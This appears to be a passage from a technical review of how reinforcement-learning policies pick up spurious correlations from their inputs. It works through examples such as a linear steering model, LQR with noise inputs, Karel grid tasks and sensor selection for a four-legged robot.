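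Lan and colleagues greatly reduced the failures by starting some training episodes from states the agent had visited earlier, favouring states whose current estimated return was low. On Humanoid, the failure rate when one SAC agent took over from another fell from 38.0% to 5.77%, with no loss in ordinary performance.

*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2026) shows how varied starting points can break a spurious correlation. An agent has to reach the centre of a cross-shaped grid. Each of the four training levels has its own background colour and starts the agent at a different end of the cross. An agent that always goes straight to the centre takes the same action whenever it sees a given colour. If it also visited the other ends, it would need every action with every colour, and the correlation would disappear. A PPO agent learned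 all four levels perfectly but failed when the background was white.

The Explore-Go method begins each training episode with a period of exploration that ignores the reward. The agent then tries to solve the task from wherever it has ended up, and trains only on this second part. Explore-Go solved the coloured cross, and it improved returns on unseen levels of Four Rooms, a larger grid world, with both PPO and DQN. It also helped in a first-person maze where the agent could observe only part of its surroundings. However, exploration uses up part of the training time, and PPO's training return in Four Rooms was lower.

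In Four Rooms, a version of DQN that explored throughout training tried more of the possible states and actions than Explore-Go did, but it generalised worse and estimated future return less accurately. Weltevrede and colleagues suggest that fitting inaccurate estimates may cause a network to learn new spurious correlations. Their experiments do not fully separate this effect from the benefit of more varied data.

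### Memorised sequences and memory

In a game without randomness, an agent can succeed without using its current observation. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this on Atari games with a program called the Brute, which records past sequences of actions and observations and mostly repeats the best one. It scored 6,909 on Asterix, compared with 3,501 for DQN. The researchers then added "sticky actions", which make the game repeat the previous action 25% of the time. The Brute's score fell to 308, while DQN still scored 3,123.

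Suau and colleagues cite this work as early evidence of policy confounding, since past actions predict the state of the game only if the agent keeps repeating them. It shows that memorising can raise an agent's score, but not that DQN had memorised anything. DQN was also both trained and scored with sticky actions, so the comparison does not measure how well a DQN agent trained without them would have handled them.

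A learned model of the environment can also be less reliable away from the agent's usual behaviour. MuZero learns such a model and plans with it. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that the model predicted return less accurately for action sequences that MuZero's policy was unlikely to choose. This is consistent with policy confounding, but a shortage of data on those sequences would have the same effect.

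Networks with memory can also depend on past observations they do not need. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, tested seven kinds of memory on ten games. Observations from much earlier in the episode affected the networks' estimates of return even in a version of each game where the current screen contained everything the agent needed. Wang and colleagues also found that unusual events could disturb the memory and alter the agent's actions long afterwards.

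### What removing an input can fix

Deleting an input cannot fix the policy in the T-Maze, because the agent needs both the signal and its location. The policy wrongly ignores the signal, but without it could only guess the goal. Removing the location would break the false link, but the best the policy could then do is follow a memorised list of moves for each signal, and it could not detect when the ice had moved the agent to the other row.

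Making an ignored input easier to observe may not stop a policy from ignoring it. In Suau's version of Key2Door, the agent could observe at every step whether it had the key, yet policies trained on expected returns still learned to rely on location. In Diversion, they learned to ignore the row even though it was always in the observation. A designer who removed every input that the trained policy did not use would delete the row and make the fault permanent.

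Removing a stand-in is more likely to work when the agent does not need that input. In the coloured cross, removing the distracting background colour would leave the policy with only the agent's position, which is what it should use. Removing the step counter would likewise leave the agent's location, which is enough to choose every move. But a policy with memory can count its own steps, so it may still choose moves by step count after the counter is removed.

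## Why extra inputs make spurious links more likely

The policies described so far failed because they relied on one or two inputs, such as a scoreboard or a step counter. Adding inputs makes this more likely, because each input that correlates with the right action during training gives the policy another way to earn the same reward, and training tends to spread the policy's response over all of them. An invented example shows how much of the response can depend on the wrong inputs.

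### Four cars with four dials

Suppose the right steering angle equals s, a measure of how sharply the road ahead bends. The policy observes s and several dashboard dials. Each dial shows either s or −s, depending on the car's wiring. Each car is one level, and its wiring never changes. Across all cars, each dial is equally likely to show s or −s.

The policy is linear, so it multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Training uses four cars with four dials each. In the first car only dial 1 is reversed, in the second only dial 2, and so on, so in every car three dials show s and one shows −s. If each dial has weight t, the dials together contribute (3t − t)s = 2ts, and the policy steers perfectly in all four cars as long as the weight on the road is 1 − 2t. The policy uses only the road when t = 0, but when t = 0.5 it ignores the road and still makes no mistakes in training.

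Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, determines which of these policies the agent learns. It starts here with all weights at zero and corrects each steering error by changing every weight in proportion to the value of its input. Corrections in all four cars raise the weight on the road. They raise a dial's weight in three cars and lower it in the fourth, so it grows half as fast. Training therefore stops with a weight of 0.5 on the road and 0.25 on each dial. In a new car, the response depends on the wiring:

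| Reversed dials | Possible cars | Steering response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 s |
| 1 | 4 (the training cars) | 1.0 s |
| 2 | 6 | 0.5 s |
| 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.5 s |

The average over all 16 possible cars is 0.5 s, half the right response. In the last car, the policy steers the wrong way.

The same reasoning works for n training cars with d dials, provided any two cars agree on exactly half of their dials. Their patterns of +1s and −1s, written σᵢ for car i, are then orthogonal.

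1. Each correction in car i adds some multiple of (1, σᵢ) to the weights, where the 1 stands for the road. The final weights are therefore a sum of these patterns with coefficients c₁, …, cₙ.
2. The weight on the road is w₀ = c₁ + … + cₙ.
3. In car k, the dials contribute d·cₖ times s. The patterns of the other cars cancel out because they agree with car k on half the dials and disagree on the rest.
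4. Steering is perfect in car k if w₀ + d·cₖ = 1. This has to hold for every car, so all the coefficients are equal, and each is 1/(n + d).
5. The weight on the road is therefore w₀ = n/(n + d).

Any other set of weights that steers perfectly in the training cars has a larger sum of squares. Song and colleagues point out that in linear regression generally, gradient descent starting from zero finds the perfect fit with the smallest norm, which is the square root of that sum.

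In a new car with random wiring, the dials' contributions average zero, so the average response is n/(n + d) of the correct one. Individual responses vary around this average. Together, the shortfall in the average and this variation make the mean squared steering error d/(n + d) times that of a car that never steers.

| Training cars | Dials | Weight on the road | Error, relative to never steering |
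|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 36 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With 36 dials, the policy is perfect in training but almost useless in a new car. A typical dial contributes little to the failure because its weight is only about 0.05. Removing one dial would raise the weight on the road from 0.100 to just 0.103, so a designer who tested the dials one at a time might conclude that all of them were harmless.

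Adding training cars helps, but driving further in the same cars does not, because every step in a car imposes the same condition on the weights. With four dials, one more training car with two reversed dials would rule out every policy except the one that uses only the road.

Extra inputs do less harm if they are weak. If the designer scaled down the dials until their combined strength equalled that of s, the weight on the road would be n/(n + 1) for any number of dials. Accurate extra inputs can even help. With 4 cars and 12 dials, using three separate readings of s instead of one would raise the total weight on s from 0.25 to 0.5.

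### A policy that learns from the cost of its actions

In the steering example, the policy is given the right action to copy. Song and colleagues studied a similar problem in which the policy learns from the consequences of its own actions. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is a standard control problem in which the next state is sₜ₊₁ = A·sₜ + B·aₜ, and each step has a cost that grows with the squares of the state and the action. The task is to keep the state near zero without using too much force. The best action is always P⋆s, a fixed matrix times the state.

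Following their model with f and g, the policy observes the state in two forms:

o = (W_c·s, W_θ·s).

The matrix W_c is the same on all levels, while W_θ is random and different on each. Both matrices preserve lengths, so either part of the observation contains the full state. The policy is a = K·o, where K has one block of weights for each part. The ideal policy has zero weight on the noise part:

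K⋆ = [P⋆W_cᵀ, 0].

On a single level, however, there is a whole family of equally good policies, one for every number α:

K_α = [α·P⋆W_cᵀ, (1 − α)·P⋆W_θᵀ].

The two blocks give α·P⋆s and (1 − α)·P⋆s when applied to the observation, and these add up to the best action. With α = 0, the policy depends entirely on the noise part. Other levels scramble the state differently, so the second block produces the wrong action there.

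To show why training does not remove this second block, Song and colleagues worked through a version with a single step. The state starts at a random s₀, the action moves it to s₀ + a₀, and the cost is half the squared length of the result. With W standing for W_c stacked on W_θ, the gradient of the cost is

(I + K·W)·Wᵀ.

Because of the factor Wᵀ, an update can change the weights only in directions that observations on the training level can take. If the state has 10 dimensions and there are 1,000 noise inputs, the observations on one level cover only 10 of 1,010 directions. The weights in the other 1,000 directions don't affect the training cost, so gradient descent doesn't change them. On a new level, the observations point in different directions, and those weights start to affect the action.

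The policy's cost on new levels has two parts. The first comes from the smallest-norm solution, which puts a weight of m/(m + 1) on the signal after training on m levels, as in the steering example with weak dials. The second comes from the random initial weights that training didn't remove. For 10 levels, with the dimensions above and initial weights with a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives about 0.05 for the first part and 50 for the second. A policy that did nothing would have a cost of 5. The second part is proportional to the square of the initial weights' size, so initial weights a tenth as large would reduce it to 0.5.

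In the full LQR problem, Song and colleagues used 100 signal inputs and 1,000 noise inputs by default, then varied the number of noise inputs. The generalisation gap grew roughly as the square root of that number. The one-step analysis does not predict this growth, because its noise part has the same total strength regardless of the number of noise inputs. Song and colleagues suggest that gradient descent tends to reach worse solutions in the full problem, where the cost is a more complicated function of the weights.

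### Larger networks can generalise better

Song and colleagues mostly found that policies with more parameters generalised better, although one might expect extra parameters to let a network fit more false cues. When they replaced the single matrix K in the LQR problem with a product of several matrices, or made the matrices in a two-layer policy wider, the generalisation gap narrowed. A product of matrices is itself a matrix, so the larger policies could not represent anything that the smaller one could not. Only the path of training changed, and it led to policies with smaller overall weights. This is implicit regularisation, a bias towards simpler solutions that comes from the network's structure and the training algorithm, without any explicit penalty on the weights.

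They then tested neural policies on simulated control tasks from the Gym collection. They used PPO to train a network with two layers of 128 units on 10 levels of each task, with 30 signal inputs and 100 noise inputs. Performance on unseen levels improved noticeably during training in CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Swimmer, but not in some of the other tasks. The same mixture of inputs can therefore harm generalisation much more in some tasks than in others. Larger networks often helped here too. Extra layers improved generalisation in CartPole with tanh units, and wider layers improved it in Swimmer with ReLU units. But deep tanh networks trained poorly on HalfCheetah, a running robot.

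The memory tests gave a similar result. IMPALA memorised far fewer levels than NatureCNN, and its larger version memorised fewer still. NatureCNN has about 600,000 parameters, IMPALA about 622,000 and the larger IMPALA about 823,000. Since NatureCNN and IMPALA are almost the same size, the difference between them must come mainly from their structure. Song and colleagues also turned the states of control tasks into artificial images, with one half the same on every level and the other half different. The three networks ranked in the same order on these images as in CoinRun, with the larger IMPALA generalising best.

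A larger network does not guarantee better generalisation. Song and colleagues trained well-known image-recognition networks on 100 levels of CoinRun, where the maximum score is 10. Almost all of them scored 10 in training, but their test scores ranged from 2.5 to 6.5. Versions of ResNet with 50, 101 and 152 layers had test scores of 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5.

A preference for small weights can also create a false link. In the car with four dials, the squared weights sum to 1 in the right policy and to 0.5 in the policy that training finds. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analyse this effect for models that predict a label, such as "boat", from an object and its background. To measure reliance on the background, they swap in an unrelated object and calculate how far the model's output still follows the original label.

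Bombari and Mondelli prove that linear regression learns no spurious correlation on average if it has enough samples to determine all the weights and no penalty on their size. Adding a ridge penalty, which is proportional to the sum of squared weights, makes the model rely on spurious features, such as the blue background in pictures of boats. The background helps on ordinary test data, where boats still tend to have blue backgrounds. The penalty that minimises error on such data lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance on the background. Bombari and Mondelli also show that a certain kind of model with far more parameters than samples behaves like linear regression with a ridge penalty, even if the researcher adds none. Over-parameterisation can therefore increase this model's reliance on a spurious feature.

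This need not contradict the LQR result, because the two comparisons differ. Bombari and Mondelli start from a case where the data already determine the right weights, so any pull towards smaller weights moves the solution away from them. In the LQR problem, many policies do equally well on a few training levels, and a pull towards smaller weights can rule out some that generalise poorly. Whether it helps depends on how small the right policy's weights are compared with those of the other policies that fit the same levels.

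More recent experiments varied the number of inputs and the number of parameters separately. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) rendered the Procgen games at resolutions from 48 × 48 to 112 × 112 pixels, a more than fivefold increase in inputs, without changing the field of view. They compared two networks, IMPALA and Impoola. IMPALA passes image features to the rest of the network through a layer with separate weights for every position in the image. At the largest width tested, this layer grows from about 2.1 million weights at the usual 64 × 64 pixels to 6.4 million at 112 × 112. Impoola first averages each feature over the whole image, so the same layer has about 33,000 weights at any resolution.

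After training on 200 easy levels, the widest Impoola network had a generalisation gap of about 0.3 at the lowest resolution and 0.23 at the highest, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is optimal. Its best test score was 0.674, at 112 × 112. IMPALA's best was 0.527, at 80 × 80, and its scores fell at higher resolutions. More pixels therefore improved generalisation in Impoola, whose size stayed fixed. The gains were largest in games with small or distant objects, such as Starpilot, and modest in CoinRun, where the usual resolution already shows the obstacles clearly. Like the extra readings of s in the steering example, the additional pixels mostly gave the agent a sharper view of things it needed.

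Trumpp and colleagues suspect that the rapid growth of one layer caused IMPALA's decline. The decline does not show that additional parameters are harmful in general, because widening the network improved its scores, and on harder levels it also benefited from the higher resolution. Additional parameters also pose a different risk from distracting inputs, which create more ways to earn the training reward. Additional parameters change which of those ways the policy learns, sometimes for the better.

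### Telling a false link from input shift

Removing an input protects against both false links and input shift. The one-step LQR problem is a simple example of input shift. The policy had learned no false link in training, but random weights left over from initialisation caused errors as soon as the observations moved in a new direction.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, make a similar distinction for supervised learning. They consider features z that do not determine the label y, and write p for probabilities in the training data and q for probabilities in the test data. Diversity shift comes from values of z that occur in only one of the two. Correlation shift comes from values that occur in both but go with different labels:

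- Diversity shift: ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over values where p(z)·q(z) = 0.
- Correlation shift: ½ ∫ √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over values where p(z)·q(z) ≠ 0.

Both measures lie between 0 and 1. Ye and colleagues tested methods designed to improve generalisation and found that most beat ordinary training on no more than one of the two kinds of shift. A designer who misidentifies which shift caused a failure may therefore choose a method that does no better than ordinary training.

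Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, analyse agents that train on clean images and encounter distractors, such as a new background, only at test. These agents cannot have learned to link the distractors to reward. According to their theory, the gap between training and test performance depends chiefly on how much the distractors change the network's internal representation of the image. Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, instead made an object's colour vary during training with properties that affect how it moves, then changed that correlation at test. Training the network to represent correlated properties separately raised test returns by an average of 77% over the same algorithm without it.

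An experiment can separate the two explanations by varying what the input does during training. For the car with the dashboard light, it would take four agents, all tested in a car whose light switches on and off at random:

| Agent | Light during training | What poor driving at test would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On before every corner | A false link, if agents 2 and 3 drive well |
| 2 | On and off at random | Difficulty learning with a distracting input |
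| 3 | Always off | Input shift, since the agent had no link to learn |
| 4 | No light | A problem unrelated to the light |

Comparing an agent that has misleading extra inputs with one that has no extra inputs doesn't establish why the first fails at test. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports such a comparison on CartPole, using eight extra inputs that encoded the best action during training and became noise at test. A PPO agent with these and the four normal inputs scored 416 in training conditions and 15 at test, while an agent with only the four normal inputs scored 500 in both. The first agent probably learned a false link, because its extra inputs encoded the best action during training. But the sudden noise might also have disrupted an agent whose extra inputs had always been constant or random, and the experiment included no such agent.

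The experiments in *Spurious Tool Use* include the missing controls. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a language model to decide when to search the web and when to run Python code, using 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. In one version, every factual question but no maths problem came with an instruction to put the answer between certain tags. The researchers then added this instruction to new maths problems, for which searching the web is no use, and measured how the model's behaviour changed.

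| Training | Change in share of searches, in percentage points | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.2 | −3.6 |
| Without the instruction | +1.5 | −5.2 |
| Instruction equally common with both kinds of question | +2.1 | −5.2 |
| Instruction with every factual question only | +21.7 | −8.6 |

In the second and third rows, the instruction was new to one model and familiar but uninformative to the other, and neither searched much more because of it. Almost all of the 21.7-point increase in searching must therefore come from the learned link. The increase was still 11.7 points when 80% of the questions with the instruction were factual, but it disappeared at 70%. Each condition had only one training run, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

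An extra input did not always produce a link. When the maths problems came with cues that suggested programming, the model used Python only slightly more on factual questions. It had barely improved at maths during training, so there may have been too little successful behaviour to link to the cue.

A learned link can explain only part of the 8.6-point fall in accuracy, which suggests another cause. The instruction lowered accuracy by 5.2 points even in the model trained without it, and by 3.6 points before any training. Making the instruction uninformative during training prevented most of the extra searches, but accuracy still fell by 5.2 points. Removing the instruction at test avoids both the extra searches and the loss of accuracy.

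## Giving the policy a smaller observation by design

A designer who suspects that some inputs will mislead a policy can leave them out from the start, but it is hard to know which ones to leave out. In one set of experiments, researchers chose the inputs based on policies written as short programs. In another, they trained a simulated robot with every sensor, measured which sensors the policy used, and retrained it with only those.

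### Policies written as programs

A programmatic policy is a short program that chooses the agent's actions. A search algorithm assembles it from a domain-specific language, which contains only the commands and conditions its designers consider relevant. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses such a language for Karel, a simulated robot on a grid. Karel can move forward, turn left or right, and pick up or put down a marker. A program can check whether the cells ahead, to the left and to the right are clear, and whether Karel's own cell contains a marker. The paper's method, LEAPS, first learns a numerical representation of programs, then searches that representation for a program that earns a high reward.

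In one task, Karel has to climb a staircase to a marker. LEAPS found a program whose main loop turns right and moves until Karel stands on a marker, so the loop checks only one condition. LEAPS earned the full return on both the 12 × 12 training grid and a 100 × 100 grid.

Results like this gave programs a reputation for generalising better than neural networks. In *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the difference came from how researchers trained the networks. In Karel, they attribute the difference to the inputs. A program typically bases each decision on one or two variables, while a network tends to use everything it receives and so has more chances to learn a spurious correlation. If this is right, a network that receives as little as the program should generalise as well as the program does.

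The programs show that having few inputs does not guarantee generalisation. In the TopOff task, Karel has to put a marker on top of every marker in the bottom row. The training rows contained three markers on average, and LEAPS found a program that performs the marker-placing routine exactly three times. Its average return was 0.81 in training but 0.21 on the large grid. In Harvester, where Karel has to collect all the markers, the best program was a fixed list of actions with no conditions. LEAPS scored 0.45 on this task in training and 0.00 on the large grid. A policy that ignores its inputs can still be specific to its training levels, because its structure can encode their size or number of markers.

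### Karel on a larger grid

Rajabpour and colleagues used PPO to train a small, fully connected network whose inputs were the same four yes-or-no perceptions the programs received, plus the agent's last action. Four perceptions and five possible last actions allow only 80 different inputs, so the policy is little more than a lookup table. It has no memory and does not receive the agent's position, so it cannot learn a rule such as "turn after six cells".

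The last action is a needed input for some of these tasks. Suppose a staircase rises to the right, with open space above it. An agent facing a step can climb it in four moves:

1. The step blocks the way ahead, so the agent turns left to face upwards.
2. It has just turned left, so it moves up.
3. It has just moved and the cells on all three sides are clear, so it turns right.
4. It has just turned right, so it moves onto the step, where the next one blocks the way.

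The four perceptions are identical at moves 3 and 4, although the agent has to turn at one and move at the other. A network with no memory would have to respond the same way to both unless it also received its last action as an input. A program avoids this problem because the point it has reached in the code determines the next command.

The table gives average returns on the training grid and then on the 100 × 100 grid. The training grids were 8 × 8 for Maze and Harvester and 12 × 12 for the rest. The first column comes from 30 training runs per task, and the others come from Trivedi and colleagues, who used five.

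| Task | Local view and last action, fully connected | Local view, LSTM | Full grid, convolutional | Full grid, fully convolutional | LEAPS program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.13 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → −0.20 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 0.97 → 0.01 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| TopOff | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.63 → 0.15 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 0.28 → 0.01 | 0.81 → 0.21 |
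| FourCorner | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.36 → 0.37 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 0.20 → 0.00 | 0.45 → 0.45 |
| Harvester | 0.59 → 0.04 | 0.32 → 0.02 | 0.90 → 0.00 | 0.46 → 0.02 | 0.45 → 0.00 |

The small network did better than the programs, solving four of the five tasks perfectly on both grids. Rajabpour and colleagues suggest that in Maze, an agent with a local view can learn to follow the wall on its right, which also works in larger mazes. This strategy would be harder to learn from a picture of the whole grid, where "wall on the right" looks different for every position and direction of the agent. A wall follower may take a long route, but test episodes in Maze could last 100,000 steps. To find the shortest path, the agent would need to know much more about the maze.

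Harvester is the exception. On the small grid, the network with the local view scored 0.59, compared with 0.90 for the convolutional network, which could see where the remaining markers were. The limit on episode length partly explains the score of 0.04 on the large grid. If every cell inside the outer wall held a marker, collecting all 9,604 would take more than 19,000 actions, but test episodes ended after 10,000. Even a perfect policy would then collect only about half of them, although 0.04 is still far below that.

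### Other differences between the Karel agents

Rajabpour and colleagues conclude that fewer inputs and a simpler network helped because they removed features that could have produced spurious correlations. The scores are consistent with this, but the comparison with the full-grid network is weaker evidence than it appears. A standard convolutional network accepts only one grid size, so Trivedi and colleagues trained a new one from scratch on the 100 × 100 grid. Its scores of about zero therefore reflect the difficulty of learning on that grid rather than a failure to transfer a policy from the small grid.

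The fully convolutional network can be tested for transfer because it accepts grids of any size. It also failed, and in StairClimber the agent tried to move away from the stairs. But the large grid has about 69 times as many cells as a 12 × 12 grid and 156 times as many as an 8 × 8 one. Trivedi and colleagues had expected such a large increase in the number of features the network must combine to cause problems. This input shift could explain the failure even if the network had learned no spurious correlation. The local view protects against both problems, since its perceptions mean the same thing on a grid of any size.

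A local view alone was also not enough. The LSTM, a network with a memory, received the same four perceptions as the programs. In Maze it scored 1.00 in training and 0.04 on the large grid, so it had learned something that worked only in small mazes. Its memory may be the reason, though nobody tested what it remembered. A network that remembers past observations can learn how many cells a corridor has or how long an episode usually lasts, whereas the small network cannot count. In the other tasks the LSTM's main problem was learning even the small grid, and in FourCorner it did equally badly on both grids.

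A decision tree trained with VIPER, a method that teaches a tree to imitate a neural network, also had a local view. It scored 0.69 in Maze on the small grid and 0.10 on the large one. Trivedi and colleagues give two likely reasons. The tree imitated a full-grid network trained only on small grids, and it always responded the same way to the same perceptions, so it could not represent some of the loops that the tasks require. The small network avoids the second problem because it also receives its last action as an input. That added input may explain its success as much as the removal of other inputs does.

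Trivedi and colleagues also ran a test with a fixed grid size. They trained agents on between 5% and 75% of the possible marker arrangements and tested them on the full set. In TopOff, the LSTM with the local view averaged between 0.23 and 0.45, compared with 0.12 to 0.17 for the full-grid network. In Harvester, the full-grid network did much better after training on half of the arrangements (0.71 compared with 0.24), but worse after training on 5% (0.04 compared with 0.31). The scores varied greatly between runs, and the two agents also differed in architecture. The results suggest that a local view can help when training covers few arrangements, but lowers scores when the agent needs to know where distant markers are.

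The new agent had other advantages. Rajabpour and colleagues searched over learning rates, network sizes and other settings, chose the best by training return, then compared the result with published scores for the older agents. In three of the tasks, they also trained it with every possible placement of the agent and goal, which can itself break a spurious correlation. The search included an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero and can make a network drop inputs. The best setting did not use this penalty, so the network seems to have gained little from dropping further inputs itself.

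None of these experiments measured a spurious correlation directly. A direct test could start from the working agent and add the inputs back one at a time, beginning with its coordinates. Raw coordinates would take new values on the larger grid, but coordinates rescaled to run from 0 to 1 would stay within the training range. If the agent with rescaled coordinates still failed because it turned at the same relative positions as in training, a spurious correlation would be a better explanation than unfamiliar input values.

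### Views centred on the agent

Karel's perceptions are an extreme case of an egocentric view, which shows the surroundings from the agent's own position. Three changes turn a picture of the whole grid into such a view. Centring keeps the agent in the middle of the picture, rotation keeps it facing the same way, and cropping removes whatever is far away.

Only cropping necessarily removes information about the surroundings. A 12 × 12 grid with a wall around it has 100 inner cells, and the agent can face four ways in each, so "wall on the right" can appear as 400 different local patterns in the full picture. After centring and rotation it appears as one, so the network does not have to relearn the same rule for each position and direction. An agent that does better with a small egocentric view may have benefited from this simplification, from the loss of misleading details, or from both. Testing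 a centred and rotated view that still shows the whole grid would help to separate the two effects.

Whoever designs the crop also has to decide how far the agent needs to see. The four perceptions are enough to follow a wall, but a driver has to see a sharp bend early enough to brake. The crop therefore has to be large enough to keep the inputs the agent needs, but making it any larger lets scenery back in.

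### Racing and parking

Rajabpour and colleagues re-examined two other tasks in which programs had seemed to generalise better. They did not rely on removing inputs in either task, so the results show what else can improve transfer to new conditions.

One task uses TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The policy receives 29 sensor readings and controls steering and acceleration. In the comparison with programs, neural policies from all three DDPG training runs had crashed on the test tracks, while programs from all three runs of a method called NDPS had completed them. Rajabpour and colleagues kept the sensors but lowered a reward coefficient, β, from 1.0 to 0.5 so that the agents learned to drive more slowly.

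| Training track | Runs | Runs that learned to complete a lap | Of these, share that completed each test track |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 | 30 | 13 | 76% on G-Track-2, 69% on E-Road |
| Aalborg | 15 | 4 | 100% on Alpine-2, 100% on Ruudskogen |

Most policies that learned the training track also completed the new ones, but fewer than half of the runs learned it. About a third of all runs on G-Track-1 and just over a quarter of all runs on Aalborg produced a policy that could drive a given test track. The 100% figure is based on only four policies.

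An agent that can drive fast around its training track without ever slowing down probably never learns to slow down for sharp turns, so it crashes at the first one on another track. A slower car has more room for error. This could explain the difference even if the faster policy learned no false cue from its sensors. The new networks also trained with a very small L1 penalty, which might have weakened their use of some sensors, but Rajabpour and colleagues attribute the improvement to the reward.

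They also conjecture that the programs may have generalised because the search could not find programs that drove the training tracks faster. A better search would then have produced programs that crashed as the networks did. On this view, the programs drove cautiously because they were poorly optimised, rather than because they used few sensors.

In the Parking task, a car has to get out of a space between two parked cars. The gap was 12.0 to 13.5 units in training and 11.0 to 12.0 at test. Fifteen neural policies trained with DQN succeeded from 86% of starting positions in training but only 18% at test. Six of them solved all 100 training positions, but none solved all the test positions. Thirty programs, produced by a method that represents a policy as a small state machine, succeeded from 26% of positions in training and 16% at test, although two of them solved every position in both.

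The programs' generalisation gap is much smaller here, at 10 percentage points compared with 68 for DQN, but their average test score is slightly lower. The gap alone would therefore be misleading, as Kirk and colleagues warned. The narrower space is also harder, so some of DQN's fall would probably occur even in a policy that had learned no spurious correlations. Getting out requires repeated movements back and forth. Rajabpour and colleagues point out that a policy that observed its last action could in principle represent these movements, but they did not find a neural policy that generalised reliably.

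### A good policy must exist, and training must find it

*Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, the 2026 version of this work, puts the three tasks into a common framework. In this framework, a representation allows generalisation if it can express a policy that generalises (expressivity) and the training algorithm can find that policy (discoverability). The researchers conclude that the programs and networks in these tasks were about equally expressive, and that changes such as fewer inputs or a more cautious reward made good policies easier for networks to find.

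In Karel, the two changes to the observation seem to have served different purposes. Adding the last action made the policy more expressive, because without it a network with no memory could not climb the stairs. Removing the rest of the grid only narrowed the set of possible policies. A network that receives the whole grid could, in principle, locate the agent, look at the cells around it and ignore everything else, but it could also learn many other rules that work on the small grid. Most of those rules cannot be expressed with only 80 possible observations.

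The LSTM shows that the first condition can hold without the second. Its memory should allow it to follow a wall, but in Maze it learned a different policy that worked equally well in training. Removing inputs can also make a good policy impossible to express. Removing the map did this in Rajabpour and colleagues' SparseMaze, where wide corridors require the agent to remember where it has been.

This framework does not depend on spurious correlations. A smaller observation can make a good policy easier to find by ruling out spurious correlations, by giving the network fewer weights to train, or by making different situations look alike. Which of these is responsible may not matter much to a designer who only wants a policy that works, but it does matter when deciding which input to remove next.

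### Choosing sensors for a four-legged robot

In Karel, the programming language determined which inputs to keep. A robot has no such list, and engineers usually choose its sensors by experience and trial and error. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, measured which inputs a trained policy used. They trained a simulated A1, a robot about the size of a small dog, to get up after a fall, to trot and to bound. Its policies received nine types of input with 64 numbers in total:

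- the angles, speeds and torques of its 12 joints
- the direction of gravity relative to its body, which shows how the body is tilted
- the position, linear velocity and angular velocity of the body
- the positions of the four feet and their contact with the ground.

Their method, integrated gradients, estimates how much each input contributes to the actions. A gradient is the rate at which an action changes when one input changes slightly. The gradient at the current input values can be misleading, because a network's response may level off: an input that has already pushed an action to its limit has a gradient near zero, even though it caused the action. Integrated gradients therefore averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, here with all inputs at zero, to their actual values x. With 25 steps along the path, the importance of input i at one moment is

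Gᵢ = Σⱼ | xᵢ · (1/25) · Σₖ ∂Fⱼ(k·x/25)/∂xᵢ |,

where Fⱼ is the jth action and k runs from 1 to 25. Yu and colleagues subtracted the average importance over all inputs and moments, set negative results to zero, rescaled the rest and added them up over the whole movement. They then averaged over the numbers that belong to each type of input, so that the 12 joint angles would not outrank the three velocities merely by being more numerous.

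In a linear policy, Gᵢ is the size of the input times the size of its weight. Suppose training the car with four dials put a weight of 0.5 on the road and 0.25 on each dial. On a bend of constant sharpness s, the road has an importance of 0.5|s| and each dial 0.25|s|. Subtracting the average, 0.3|s|, leaves only the road above zero, so a designer who followed the ranking would correctly remove the dials. But if the policy brakes only when the dashboard light comes on, the light gets all the importance and the same designer would keep it and remove the road. The method measures how much the policy uses each input, so it identifies the right inputs to keep only if training went well.

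For the robot, four types of input accounted for about 80% of the total: joint angles, the direction of gravity, the body's linear velocity and its angular velocity. The ranking changed little on uneven ground or at different stride rates. Yu and colleagues then trained new policies on these inputs, using the first two types for getting up, the first three for trotting and all four for bounding. The table shows their performance as a percentage of what policies with all 64 inputs achieved, averaged over five measures such as speed, posture and energy use. Neither the flying box nor the rubble appeared in training.

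| Skill | Sensor inputs kept, out of 64 | Flat ground | Hit by a 10 kg box | Rubble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting up | 15 | 94.7% | 101.1% | 96.8% |
| Trotting | 18 | 99.1% | 100.6% | 101.3% |
| Bounding | 21 | 93.7% | 97.4% | 96.1% |

Removing about two thirds or more of the inputs thus preserved performance in unseen conditions but did not clearly improve it. The policies with fewer inputs may have lost a little less when conditions changed, since the percentages for all three skills are higher in both unseen conditions than on flat ground. But the differences are small, and the policies also trained from different starting poses. Those with all the inputs began each training episode in a random pose, while those with the key inputs began in poses that the researchers had designed for the skill. Yu and colleagues credit the designed poses with producing more stable movements.

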